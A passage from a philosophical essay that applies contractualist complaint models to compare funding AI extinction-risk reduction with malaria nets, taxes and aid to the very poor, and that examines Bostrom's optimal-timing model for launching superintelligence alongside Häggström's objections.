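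Salein (2025), in *Leaving Principle Contractualism Behind?*, objects that this still leaves out what people do together. Salomon argues that littering is wrong, even when one person's litter makes no real difference, because the litterer is unfair to the neighbours whose restraint gives her clean streets. Salein imagines fortunate neighbourhoods from which the wind carries all the litter into poorer ones nearby. People in the fortunate neighbourhoods gain nothing from each other's restraint, because the wind cleans their streets anyway. No single person's lifetime of litter seriously burdens anyone, but together they can make the poorer streets filthy, and littering is still wrong.

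Safety work is closer to Salomon's case than to Salein's. A person who never contributes still enjoys the lower risk that others pay for, so Salomon could call that person's policy unfair once enough others contribute. Salein doubts that Salomon can say this. In Salein's view, people act unfairly when they do what they could not allow others in their position to do, but a maxim covers only one person's conduct. He concludes that contractualists should not be too quick to abandon principles, but he accepts that Salomon's problem about uncooperative worlds needs an answer.

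Moving to principles also puts more money on both sides of the comparison. GiveWell (2026) has directed over $600 million to net campaigns in total. With $10 billion, donors could buy about 1.7 billion nets at $6 each, some 18 times as many as GiveWell's largest grant funded and probably far more than people in malarial areas could use. If everyone accepted a principle of giving to the strongest complaints, donors would therefore run out of people without nets before reaching the break-even budget. They would then turn to other complaints, including those of patients whom an operation could save from certain death. Safety work that lowers risk by 1 in 1,000 always loses a pairwise comparison with those patients.

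A more moderate principle might be that donors should pay for all the cheap ways of preventing deaths among the very poor, then put the rest of their money into reducing risks that everyone shares. That would be a good principle if most donors accepted it, but at present they do not, and the supply of mosquito nets is not secure. GiveWell expects large cuts by the US President's Malaria Initiative and the Global Fund, two of the main funders of malaria programmes. Nets are therefore still a real alternative for a donor who has to take other donors' behaviour as it is.

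### Paying for safety out of taxes

Money for AI safety does not have to come from aid. A government can tax its citizens and spend the money on lowering their own risk, and most of the people who lose would otherwise have spent it on themselves.

Shulman and Thornley argue for such spending in the United States. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Spread evenly over the decades, these give the average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The minimum reduction they estimate, 0.1 percentage points, would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

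They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range. They then apply a steep discount of 7 per cent a year, as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade and all the costs at the start. The benefit is still $646 billion, against a cost of $400 billion. Americans who are already alive would receive about 80 per cent of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the cost. If the reduction is 0.5 points and they use the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a 3 per cent discount, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

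A non-aggregationist can redo this calculation for one person. The measures cost about $1,200 per American, or $120 a year. They reduce the average American's risk of death by 1 in 1,800, which on the same cautious assumptions is worth about $2,000 to her. If everyone were like her, each person would have reason to accept the tax for her own safety alone.

An 80-year-old taxpayer has fewer years to protect and might prefer to keep her $1,200. But pairwise comparison does not require everyone to gain. It compares her complaint, the loss of $120 a year, with that of a young person who would pay considerably more than that for the protection. A flat charge is harder to defend for someone very poor, for whom $120 could mean going without food. A tax proportional to income would take about 0.14 per cent, or $28 a year from someone who earns $20,000.

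Cost matters to this argument in a way it does not in the comparison with nets. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point reduction in risk. That is $3,000 per American, more than the protection is worth to each of them on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures. If several countries with three times the US population in total shared the cost, it would be $1,000 per person, and everyone would still get the whole reduction. Sharing the cost weakens each taxpayer's complaint against the measure without weakening the complaints in favour of it.

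Jones reaches much larger sums for his representative person. For small risks, he gives a simple test of whether she should spend anything at all:

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay > 1.

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and willingness to pay is how many years of income she would give up to eliminate all of it. In his baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so she should spend a good deal. The best amount is 15.8 per cent of income a year, and it stays above 5 per cent when he changes one assumption at a time. It is 8.3 per cent if the risk is half as large, 7.2 per cent if a year's GDP would eliminate only a fifth of the removable risk, and 10.2 per cent if the danger is 20 years away. When he lets the risk range up to 10 per cent in his simulations, the average best amount rises from 8.1 to 20.7 per cent of GDP, though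 the best amount is still nothing in about one run in eight. Gilson quotes him as admitting that he cannot give the exact number.

Poorer people might reasonably object to a tax that large. In Jones's utility function, the less a person consumes, the fewer years of consumption her remaining life is worth to her, because she needs more of her money for essentials. If we extend the function to people below the average, those who live on less than roughly two-fifths of average American consumption, or about $22,000 a year, would oppose any spending funded by a tax that took the same share from everyone. A contractualist who accepted Jones's estimates would therefore have to put most of the cost on richer people, whose complaints about losing income are weaker.

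A Congolese mother could still object that the same taxes would have paid for nets. The best answer comes from the cinema ticket case. If people may keep some of their money for their own purposes, as Salomon and most contractualists think, they may spend it on smoke alarms, and they may have their government buy protection that nobody can buy alone. This permission covers only money that people would otherwise have kept, so if a government pays for AI safety with money it has been giving to malaria programmes, the comparison with nets applies again. Shulman and Thornley's minimum of 1 in 1,800 is then weaker than the 1 in 690 that each extra net brings. Their best guess of 1 in 360 would be better than the average net, though it might still be less than what a net does for a newborn.

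## People in extreme poverty have complaints on both sides

Rethink Priorities opens its case for malaria nets by asking the reader to imagine justifying a gift to some other cause to a desperately poor person who may die, or whose child may die, because the money went elsewhere. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill this person and their child too, so they have a complaint against the neglect of AI safety as well as the neglect of aid, although the scene puts poor people and the beneficiaries of AI safety on opposite sides of the choice. The donor can truthfully tell them that safety work protects their child. Whether that is a good enough answer depends on which option would do more for the child.

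### Extreme poverty and child deaths

According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, one in ten, live on less than $3 a day after adjusting for price differences. That share has not changed since 2019, and the bank expects the number to rise by 2030 unless incomes grow faster. Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026) links incomes below this line to a lack of basic needs such as food and shelter. The World Bank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade?* finds that the poorest people are increasingly young, rural, and living in Africa's poorest regions. Their youth strengthens their complaints about AI.

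Their children also face a danger today. UNICEF's *Child survival* defines the under-five mortality rate as a newborn's probability of dying before her fifth birthday. Worldwide it was 37.4 per 1,000 in 2024, or 1 in 27. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026) lists only three countries with rates above 100: Niger, Nigeria and Somalia. In Niger the rate was 110.7, or about one child in nine, according to UNICEF's *Niger*. The rate can be higher still among a country's poorest households, up to 151 per 1,000.

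Many of these deaths come very early. Of every 1,000 children born in Niger, 66 die before their first birthday, 33 of them in the first month. A child there who reaches her first birthday has a 4.8 per cent chance of dying before she turns five, almost the same as the higher of the two AI exposures in the table.

| Risk to a child | Probability |
|---|---|
| Newborn in Niger dies before five | 11.1% |
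| Newborn in sub-Saharan Africa dies before five | 7.2% |
| One-year-old in Niger dies before five | 4.8% |
| Newborn anywhere in the world dies before five | 3.7% |
| AI kills her, on a high estimate | 5% |
| AI kills her, on a low estimate | 1% |

The mortality figures are also estimates, because only about 60 countries register births and deaths completely. For most poor countries, UNICEF and its partners rely on surveys that ask women whether their children have survived. Still, those surveys count actual deaths, which isn't possible for an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened.

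### What one child would choose

A newborn in Niger faces a risk of dying before five that is more than twice the higher AI figure and 11 times the lower one, so she would gain more from having that risk removed completely than from having the AI risk removed completely. But no donor can offer her that. A malaria net protects her only against malaria, and only in part. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) attributes 17 per cent of the world's deaths between one month and five years of age to malaria. At that share, malaria would kill about 13 of every 1,000 newborns in Niger. The share there is probably higher, because malaria is concentrated in Africa, but a risk of 1.3 per cent is close to the low AI estimate and only about a quarter of the high one.

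A new net may also go unused. In Niger, 96 per cent of households own at least one treated net, yet only 34 per cent of young children had slept under one the night before the survey. A charity might do more for a child there by persuading families to use the nets they own than by delivering another.

A net lowered the Congolese newborn's risk of death in the previous section by about 1 in 270. Suppose she will live to 72 unless malaria kills her at two or AI kills her later. The net then gives her an expected 70/270 extra years of life, or about 95 days. The table shows what a safety programme would have to do to give her as much.

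| When the catastrophe would come | Years she would lose | Risk reduction that matches the net | As a share of a 5% exposure | As a share of a 1% exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | 70 | 1 in 270 | 7% | 37% |
| In 10 years | 62 | 1 in 240 | 8% | 42% |
| In 30 years | 42 | 1 in 160 | 12% | 62% |
| In 50 years | 22 | 1 in 85 | 24% | More than all of it |

For an average net, which lowers risk by about 1 in 1,000, each share would be roughly a quarter as large. She should still prefer the net to anything an ordinary donor could do about AI. But cancelling the company's project, which raises everyone's risk by one percentage point, would do more for her than the net, unless the catastrophe was more than about 46 years away.

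A child who dies of malaria never reaches the AI danger, so the two risks affect each other. Let m be the probability that she dies of something else before the danger comes, and a the probability that AI kills her if she is still alive. Her probability of surviving both is

(1 − m) × (1 − a).

With m at 11 per cent and a at 5 per cent, lowering m by one percentage point raises her chance of surviving by 0.95 points, while lowering a by one point raises it by 0.89 points. The difference slightly favours the net. Each programme is also worth more to her if the other succeeds, since safety work does nothing for a child who has died of malaria and a net does little for a child whom AI will kill the following year.

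Very pessimistic forecasts therefore reduce the value of aid as well as raising the value of safety work. If there were a 70 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone in three years, a child saved from malaria at two could expect about 22 more years of life instead of 70. A safety programme would then match the net if it lowered her risk of being killed by AI by 1 in 860, which is less than a five-hundredth of that 70 per cent risk.

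If the danger is decades away, however, the net has an advantage that the table leaves out. It can help her only if it arrives in the next few years, but someone may still be able to pay for safety work later. How much this matters depends on how long the research takes and how far money can speed it up.

### Her complaint is the difference between the two

The previous section compared the whole benefit of a net with the whole benefit of safety work. That comparison overstates the complaint of a child who would get the net. Her complaint is about the difference between the two options, and the safety work would help her too. If a net lowers her risk by r and safety work lowers it by Δq, her complaint against funding safety work is

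(r − Δq) × L,

where L is again what she would lose by dying. A person who would get no net has a complaint of Δq × L against funding nets. The two are equal when Δq is half of r.

With an r of 1 in 1,000, safety work therefore ties with nets in a pairwise comparison if it lowers each person's risk by just 1 in 2,000. This cuts the break-even budget in the previous section's example from $10 billion to $5 billion. At that point the child would still choose the net for herself. But pairwise comparison no longer favours her, because other people who would get no net, some of them just as poor, would lose as much if AI safety were neglected as she would lose, on balance, if aid were neglected.

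The overlap doesn't weaken the complaint of a patient who will die next week without an operation, because he will not live to benefit from safety work. It also makes little difference on the ex post view, where the strongest complaint in favor of nets belongs to whichever child would in fact die of malaria. Lowering the AI risk does not help a child who would die before the danger comes.

Someone who adds up lives can also compare safety work and nets for the extreme poor as a group. In the previous section's example, $1 billion of safety work saves 820,000 lives, including those of about 81,000 people in extreme poverty. The same money spent on nets saves 200,000 lives. If all the nets went to people in extreme poverty, they would save about two and a half times as many of them as safety work would.

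### Priority to the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more if the person who receives it is badly off. The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's case of a father who must choose between moving to the suburbs, which would be better for his healthy child, and moving to the city, where his sick child could get treatment. Parfit puts the healthy child's well-being at 25 in the suburbs and 20 in the city, and the sick child's at 9 in the suburbs and 10 in the city. The healthy child has more at stake, but Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the sick child because he is worse off.

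The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism using a function g of each person's lifetime well-being w. The function always rises with w, but more slowly the higher w is, so an extra point of well-being has more moral value when it goes to someone with less. One outcome is better than another if the sum of everyone's g(w) is larger.

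A non-aggregationist can't accept the sum, but she can keep g. Voorhoeve's *Should Losses Count?* shows how, using an interpretation of Scanlon's theory called the Complaint Model. A person's complaint against an option is the moral value of the life she would have had under the option best for her, minus the moral value of the life she gets. Suppose the moral value of a life is the square root of its well-being. A woman who gets a well-being of 49 when she could have had 79 has a complaint of about 1.9, and a man who gets 48 when he could have had 52 has a complaint of about 0.3. If instead he gets 0 when he could have had 4, his complaint is 2, which is stronger than hers. He is so badly off that missing out on 4 points gives him a stronger complaint than missing out on 30 gives her.

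Giving priority to the worse off usually makes no difference in a pairwise comparison of aid and AI safety, because very poor people have complaints on both sides. Suppose a death counts three times as much when the victim is extremely poor, and compare the programmes that cost $1 billion. A child who would get a net faces an extra 10 in 10,000 risk of death without it, and an extra 1 in 10,000 without the safety work. Her complaint against choosing safety work is therefore 9 in 10,000 before weighting.

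| Who has the complaint | Against | Strength without priority | Strength with a weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor child who would get a net | Funding safety work | 9 | 27 |
| Equally poor child who would get no net | Funding nets | 1 | 3 |
| Child in a comfortable family | Funding nets | 1 | 1 |

The aid complaint is nine times as strong as the strongest AI complaint in both columns. If k is the weight for poverty, the comparison is between k × (r − Δq) × L and k × Δq × L, so k cancels. Giving priority to the poor strengthens the aid complaint only relative to the AI complaints of richer people, and those complaints can be ignored in a pairwise comparison as long as someone as poor as the person with the aid complaint has the same complaint about AI.

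The result holds only if the aid fails to reach somebody equally poor. A billion dollars would buy nets for 200 million people at $5 each, and more than 600 million others in extreme poverty would still have none. Reaching everyone below the $3-a-day line would take about $4 billion. After that, the strongest AI complaint would belong to someone who lives on slightly more than $3 a day, and any reasonable weighting would give her almost the same weight as someone just below the line. The World Bank counts 3.7 billion people who live on less than $8.30 a day, so even much larger donations would leave many poor people with AI complaints.

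Giving priority to people in extreme poverty matters more if complaints are added up, because most of the people whom safety work protects are not extremely poor. In the same example, if all the nets go to people in extreme poverty, the two programmes come out equal when those people's complaints get a weight of about 6.2. A greater weight favours nets. Limited aggregation gives the same result once everyone's AI complaints are relevant. Extra weight for the poor also makes it harder for richer people's complaints to pass the threshold.

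The cancelling result holds even if the strength of a poor person's claim depends on how she compares with the people competing against her, as well as on how badly off she is. Lange's *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?* examines two theories that disagree on this point. Restricted prioritarianism bases a claim's strength on what the person would gain and her absolute level of well-being, while the competing claims view also considers how she compares with others. The competing claims view would strengthen a poor child's claim against a comfortable child's, but not against that of an equally poor child in the next district who is also exposed to AI.

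### A shorter and harder life

The result assumes that the strongest AI complaint belongs to someone poor. This may be false if we measure complaints by the well-being people would lose, because a poor person who dies often loses fewer years of life, and those years would have been harder. Suppose a comfortable person lives to 81 and each year of her life is worth one point, while a poor person lives to 72 and each year is worth half a point. Their lifetime totals are 81 and 36. If AI killed them both at 32, the comfortable person would have had 32 points and lost 49, while the poor person would have had 16 and lost 20.

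Prioritarianism alone doesn't determine whose loss is more serious, because it is compatible with many different functions. The table uses three, each giving more priority to the worse off than the one above it.

| How we measure the loss | Comfortable person | Poor person | Whose complaint is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being, with no priority | 49 | 20 | The comfortable person's, by 2.5 times |
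| Square root | 3.3 | 2 | The comfortable person's, by 1.7 times |
| Logarithm | 0.93 | 0.81 | The comfortable person's, by 1.1 times |
| Minus one over well-being | 0.019 | 0.035 | The poor person's, by 1.8 times |

If both children die as newborns, no function that gives priority based on lifetime well-being can give the poor child the stronger complaint. Such priority goes to people whose whole lives go badly, and death leaves both children equally badly off, with a lifetime total of about zero. The comfortable child would also have had more if she had lived.

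This changes who has the strongest AI complaint, but it doesn't weaken the poor child's AI complaint relative to her complaint about the net. Her shorter and harder life reduces what she loses by dying of malaria as much as what she loses by dying in an AI catastrophe at the same age. It does strengthen richer people's complaints about AI relative to her complaint about malaria. If nobody had priority, a comfortable newborn with 81 points to lose would have a complaint 2.25 times as strong as that of a poor newborn with 36 who faced the same risk.

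A contractualist will probably find that unacceptable. It would mean telling a mother in Niger that her child's death counts for less because the child was going to be poor. They could instead treat every early death as grounds for an equally strong complaint, whatever the person's life would have been like. L is then the same for everyone, and the cancelling result holds again.

### Being badly off now

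A different objection is that a hungry person already has a complaint, while someone exposed to AI only might have one later. Nagel's remark about his sick child can be read in two ways. On the first, being badly off makes every benefit to a person more urgent, including protection from AI, so the extra weight cancels as before. On the second, the complaint is about the hardship itself, so only help that relieves the hardship answers it, and safety work does not relieve it.

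On this second reading, a lot depends on the kind of aid. A bed net prevents fevers and deaths but leaves a family about as poor as it was, so the family's poverty adds little to the case for it. Poverty adds more to the case for money, food or schooling. Suppose a cash gift raised the quality of a poor person's year from 0.5 to 0.6. If a full life is worth 36 points, a safety programme would have to lower a newborn's risk of imminent death by 1 in 360 to benefit her as much.

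The calculation already counts the gift in full, because she is sure to benefit, and discounts the safety work by its probability, so the certainty of her hardship is not a further reason. Anyone who also gives extra weight to hardship because it is happening now needs to explain why the present matters more, since a child who would starve next year also has a serious complaint today.

Injustice is one possible explanation. Some people are poor because others wronged them or their ancestors, and they may be owed help in a way that a person at risk from AI is not. Rethink Priorities doubts that such claims always come first. In its example, a man who maliciously broke Ann's window can either repair it or save a stranger, Carl, from a slow and agonising death. He owes Ann the repair, but he should save Carl. By the same reasoning, a large enough risk of death can outweigh a claim of injustice.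 This supports AI safety only when the available action would substantially reduce the risk.

### Expected and final well-being

When outcomes are uncertain, we can judge who is worse off by how well each person's life can be expected to go or by how well it ends up going. Contractualists who hold an ex ante view use the first measure, so they would give extra weight to people whose prospects are poor.

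Otsuka's *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility* describes prioritarianism as the view that equal improvements in well-being matter less the better off a person is in absolute terms. Prioritarians disagree about when to apply this weighting. One version applies it to final well-being, working out the moral value of each possible life and then averaging over the possibilities. The other averages a person's well-being over the possibilities first and then applies the weighting.

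The choice between a bed net and safety work can depend on the order even when only one child is involved. The poor child's full life is worth 36 points, but she gets almost nothing if malaria kills her in infancy and 16 if AI kills her at 32. Suppose the net lowers her malaria risk by 1 in 1,000 and a safety programme lowers her AI risk by 1 in 500. The weighted column again uses square roots.

| Option | Death it makes less likely | Expected gain in well-being | Expected gain if priority applies to final well-being |
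|---|---|---|---|
| Net | In infancy (0 instead of 36) | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| Safety programme | At 32 (16 instead of 36) | 0.040 | 0.004 |

The safety programme is better for her in expectation, so she would have reason to choose it if she could. Priority for expected well-being also favours the programme, because the higher expectation always has the higher moral value. Priority for final well-being favours the net, because a death in infancy is the worst way her life could go. It would still favour the net if a million children were in exactly her position, even though, as far as anyone could know, that choice would be against the interests of every one of them. Frick's doctor could not follow this view, because he wanted to tell each family that he had done what was best for their child.

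Defenders of final well-being can answer that an average doesn't describe how each child's life will go. Some of the children will die in infancy and end up much worse off than people killed at 32. Parfit's *Another Defence of the Priority View* gives some weight to people's prospects, but critics object that he never explains why prospects should matter in themselves, when what seems to matter is how a life actually goes.

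Voorhoeve makes an argument that points the same way, though his case involves no risk. On an island, 900 people have a disease that worsens a little each day until they are treated. A driver bringing the treatment can take one of two roads. On the first, he treats one patient a day from day 1 to day 900. On the second, he treats the last of those patients on day 2 and everyone else two days later than on the first road. The first road gives the last patient 898 extra days of decline, and the second gives nobody more than two, so the Complaint Model chooses the second. Yet on the second road, treatment comes a day later for every place in the queue. The first person is treated on day 2 instead of day 1, and the last on day 901 instead of day 900.

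Voorhoeve concludes that we should reject the model, and that allowing complaints to be added up would either leave the problem in place or turn the model into prioritarianism. Someone who agrees with him will focus less on what each named person loses and more on how badly off the worst-off people are. If she applies this to final outcomes, the worst off include infants who die of malaria and infants whom AI would kill. Any child killed that young has a lifetime total near zero, whether her family was rich or poor, so priority to the worse off gives little reason to choose between the two causes. It favours whichever programme prevents more of the earliest deaths. For a given reduction in risk, it favours the bed net if the AI danger is 30 years away, and neither programme if the danger is immediate and the victims are equally young.

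## Complaints against building advanced AI and complaints against waiting

Most of the complaints discussed so far are against donors and governments that could lower the risk from AI but spend their money on something else. A company that builds dangerous AI creates part of the risk, so a person can complain to it about all the danger its project adds to her life, not only about the marginal reduction in risk that a donor or government could have funded.

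### Creating a danger and failing to remove one

Even if a company added no more risk than a donor could have removed, there would be reasons to judge the company more strictly. A donor who buys bed nets instead of reducing AI risk does not change anyone's chance of being killed by AI, whereas the company makes people less safe than if it did nothing. The donor can also say that someone else needed her money more, since no donor can help everyone. The company has no similar excuse, because it can avoid endangering anyone by not going ahead.

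How the company treats people also matters. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) borrows the philosopher Rahul Kumar's distinction between two kinds of reason for rejecting a principle. Some concern what a person stands to gain or lose, and others concern what it means to allow a certain kind of conduct at all. Suppose a principle let a man aim a gun with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger once, as long as he paid full compensation for any injury. Endörfer thinks contractualists of every kind will call this wrong, because the stranger can object to the conduct itself.

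In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), a taxi driver asks a family whether he should try to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver did at least ask. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares him with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people he might be endangering.

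Häggström also warns against judging each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from continued AI development. If every new model were allowed that much risk, 35 releases would be more likely than not to kill everyone. A person's complaint is about her total risk, so companies should not be able to weaken it by dividing that risk among many releases.

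People are nevertheless sometimes permitted to impose risks on others. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. Jeb bears a risk for other people's benefit. Ambulances that speed through red lights also endanger everyone, but the philosopher Aaron James points out that each of us may need one some day and so has reason to accept the danger. Whether an AI developer's project is more like the aeroplane or the ambulance depends on what the people it endangers could gain from it.

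### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher long known for his warnings about extinction, asks when launching a superintelligent AI would be best for people who already exist. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such an AI, which would be far more capable than any human, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette.

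His simplest model is a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average living person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1 / 0.0007, or 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

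(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Better lives raise the limit further, because each year after a successful launch then counts for more.

| Years left after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking if life is no better | Highest risk worth taking if life is twice as good |
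|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 50% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

The 97 per cent figure depends almost entirely on the assumption about ageing. A person who doubts that superintelligence would let people live for centuries has no reason to accept a risk nearly that high.

### How long to wait

Few people think that launching now or never are the only options. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting allows safety research to lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. If the launch comes after t years, a living person's expected remaining life is

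years lived before the launch + S(t) × (1 − P(t)) × 1,400,

where S(t) is her chance of living until the launch and P(t) is the chance that the launch kills everyone. He assumes that people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year before the launch and that P falls by a fixed percentage each year. The best moment to launch comes when

P = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + r),

where d₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), d₁ is the rate afterwards (0.0007), and r is the speed at which the risk falls. At that point, another year of waiting would cost people as much life expectancy through ordinary deaths as it would gain them through greater safety. The table works out the formula for several cases.

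| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile | Best wait if the risk is now 20% | Best wait if it is now 50% | Best wait if it is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, the best wait is longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate. If it falls slowly, waiting isn't worthwhile, and if it falls very fast, a short wait is enough. For example, if the risk of extinction is 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately and accept that risk.

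Bostrom also finds that it is better to wait longer if people care less about the distant future, unless life after the launch would be so much better that impatience favours an early start. A longer wait is better too if an extra year matters less to someone who already expects to live hundreds. In another version, safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can study it directly. A pause of months or a few years is then usually most valuable just before deployment, and moving quickly until then can be better than slowing down earlier. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests with uncertain results, the best plan is to launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they do not, rather than on a fixed date.

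By assuming a constant death rate, the model considerably understates how long the average person has reason to wait. At 1 in 40 a year, 22 per cent of the people now alive would die within ten years. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 620 million in ten years, or less than 8 per cent of 8.2 billion people. The average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most of the deaths come late. With the current death rate of about 0.76 per cent a year, and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting would remain worthwhile until the risk was about 6 per cent, not 19 per cent.

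Bostrom does not think his models settle what governments should do. A pause could come too early, drive research into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. It could also let computing power build up and make later progress more sudden. He thinks the least risky kind of pause is one in which a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

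### Who would want an early launch

The best launch date for advanced AI differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people, because they may not live to see a later one. Poor and miserable people should also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds. He concludes that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best wait, since they are mostly people who would prefer an earlier launch.

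The argument for launching now is stronger for the sick than for the poor. Suppose we can launch now with a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, or in ten years with a 5 per cent risk, and success brings 1,400 more years of life. Launching now gives everyone an 80 per cent chance of those years. Waiting gives a person a 95 per cent chance if she is still alive in ten years, so she should prefer to launch now only if her chance of dying before then is more than about 16 per cent. Many 80-year-olds and cancer patients face a risk that high, but most poor people do not. Even a newborn in Niger, whose chance of dying before five is 11.1 per cent, would probably do slightly better to wait.

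Poverty matters more when success improves life without lengthening it much. Take a poor 25-year-old with 45 years left who is sure to survive the next ten. If each year after a successful launch is worth 1 to her and each year before it is worth v, launching now gives her 0.8 × 45 = 36, and waiting gives her 10v + 0.95 × 35 = 10v + 33.25. She should want the earlier launch only if her present life is less than about 28% as good as the one she would get. She would also need some assurance that the benefits would reach her.

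Anyone who gives priority to the worse off must decide how age affects who counts as badly off. Bostrom rejects the view that a person is better off just because she has already lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. The child's claim to the dose does not seem stronger. He prefers to judge how badly off people are by the years they have left or by the total length of their lives. He thinks both measures mostly favour an earlier launch, though he is less sure about total length in poor countries.

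On the "full cup" view, years beyond about 70 add little to a life. If so, the best wait before building advanced AI would be considerably longer, because the young would have the most to lose and the old would have little to gain. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view mistake the effects of illness and loneliness, which often come with old age, for effects of age itself. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

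### An 85-year-old and a 25-year-old

We can restate the argument as complaints using the choice between launching now at a 20 per cent risk and launching in ten years at a 5 per cent risk. As a rough assumption, an 85-year-old has six years left on average and a one-in-five chance of living another ten, while a 25-year-old has 55 years left on average and a 99 per cent chance of living another ten. The table gives each person's expected remaining years.

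| What success brings | 85-year-old, launch now | 85-year-old, wait | 25-year-old, launch now | 25-year-old, wait | Strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra years | 4.8 | 6.0 | 44 | 52.7 | The 25-year-old's against launching (8.7 years) |
| 20 extra years | 20.8 | 9.8 | 60 | 71.6 | The 25-year-old's against launching (11.6), just ahead of the 85-year-old's against waiting (11.0) |
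| 1,400 years in all | 1,120 | 271 | 1,120 | 1,327 | The 85-year-old's against waiting (849) |

If success does not lengthen life, even the 85-year-old should want to wait. The case shifts toward launching once success adds about 21 years. At 1,400 years, her complaint against waiting is four times as strong as the 25-year-old's against launching. Someone who rejects aggregation and takes the ex ante view should therefore launch now if they believe in radical life extension, and wait if they do not.

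Giving priority to people whose whole lives go worst changes the middle case most. If we use the square root of total lifespan, as in the previous section's example, the 25-year-old's complaint is about 1.4 times as strong as the 85-year-old's when success adds 20 years. At 1,400 years, the 85-year-old's complaint is still nearly four times as strong. The extra weight for poverty mostly cancels out, as it did with aid, because there are poor people of every age.

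A patient who will die tomorrow, but whom a successful launch would save at once, may have a stronger complaint against waiting than the 85-year-old. The patient loses an expected 1,120 years if we wait. If we raise the immediate risk from 20 per cent and keep the later risk at 5 per cent, the patient's complaint remains stronger than the 25-year-old's until the immediate risk reaches about 53 per cent. Pairwise comparison would thus have us accept a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone to avoid letting one person die.

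New treatments would take time to reach people. If they took five years, a patient with a week to live would gain nothing from a launch. But an 85-year-old with a 55 per cent chance of living five more years, and a 3 per cent chance of living fifteen, would still have a complaint worth about 570 years, while the 25-year-old's would still be worth about 205.

Adding up complaints gives the opposite answer. The 25-year-old's complaint is about a quarter as strong as the 85-year-old's, so it would be relevant on many versions of limited aggregation, and most people alive are on the 25-year-old's side. Numbers can also matter to contractualists who hold the ex post view. Endörfer suggests that when people will die whichever rule we adopt, these contractualists can choose the rule under which fewer die, which is why ambulances may speed. Launching now at a 20 per cent risk would kill 1.64 billion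 people on average. If we waited ten years, about 620 million people would die of ordinary causes, and launching at a 5 per cent risk would then kill another 380 million on average, for a total of one billion. If ten years of research lowered the risk only to 15 per cent, the total would be about 1.76 billion, and launching now would be better.

Distinguishing between endangering people and failing to save them is another way to avoid the coin toss. The developer would endanger the 25-year-old, whereas someone who waits would fail to save the 85-year-old from dying of old age. If a complaint about an imposed danger counted at least five times as much as a complaint about a missed rescue, the 25-year-old would have the stronger complaint even at 1,400 years. Nobody has shown that five is the right number. Still, most people accept that we may not endanger a crowd to save one patient, even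 if the patient would gain a very long life.

### Häggström's criticism and other objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the case for hurrying "abhorrent". He objects first that Bostrom counts only living people, although Bostrom's earlier work on extinction emphasised future generations. Bostrom acknowledges that he has left the other perspective for later, but Häggström thinks this lets him publish a reckless conclusion and then disown it. The objection has little force for someone who asks only what living people can complain about on their own behalf, since she makes the same restriction.

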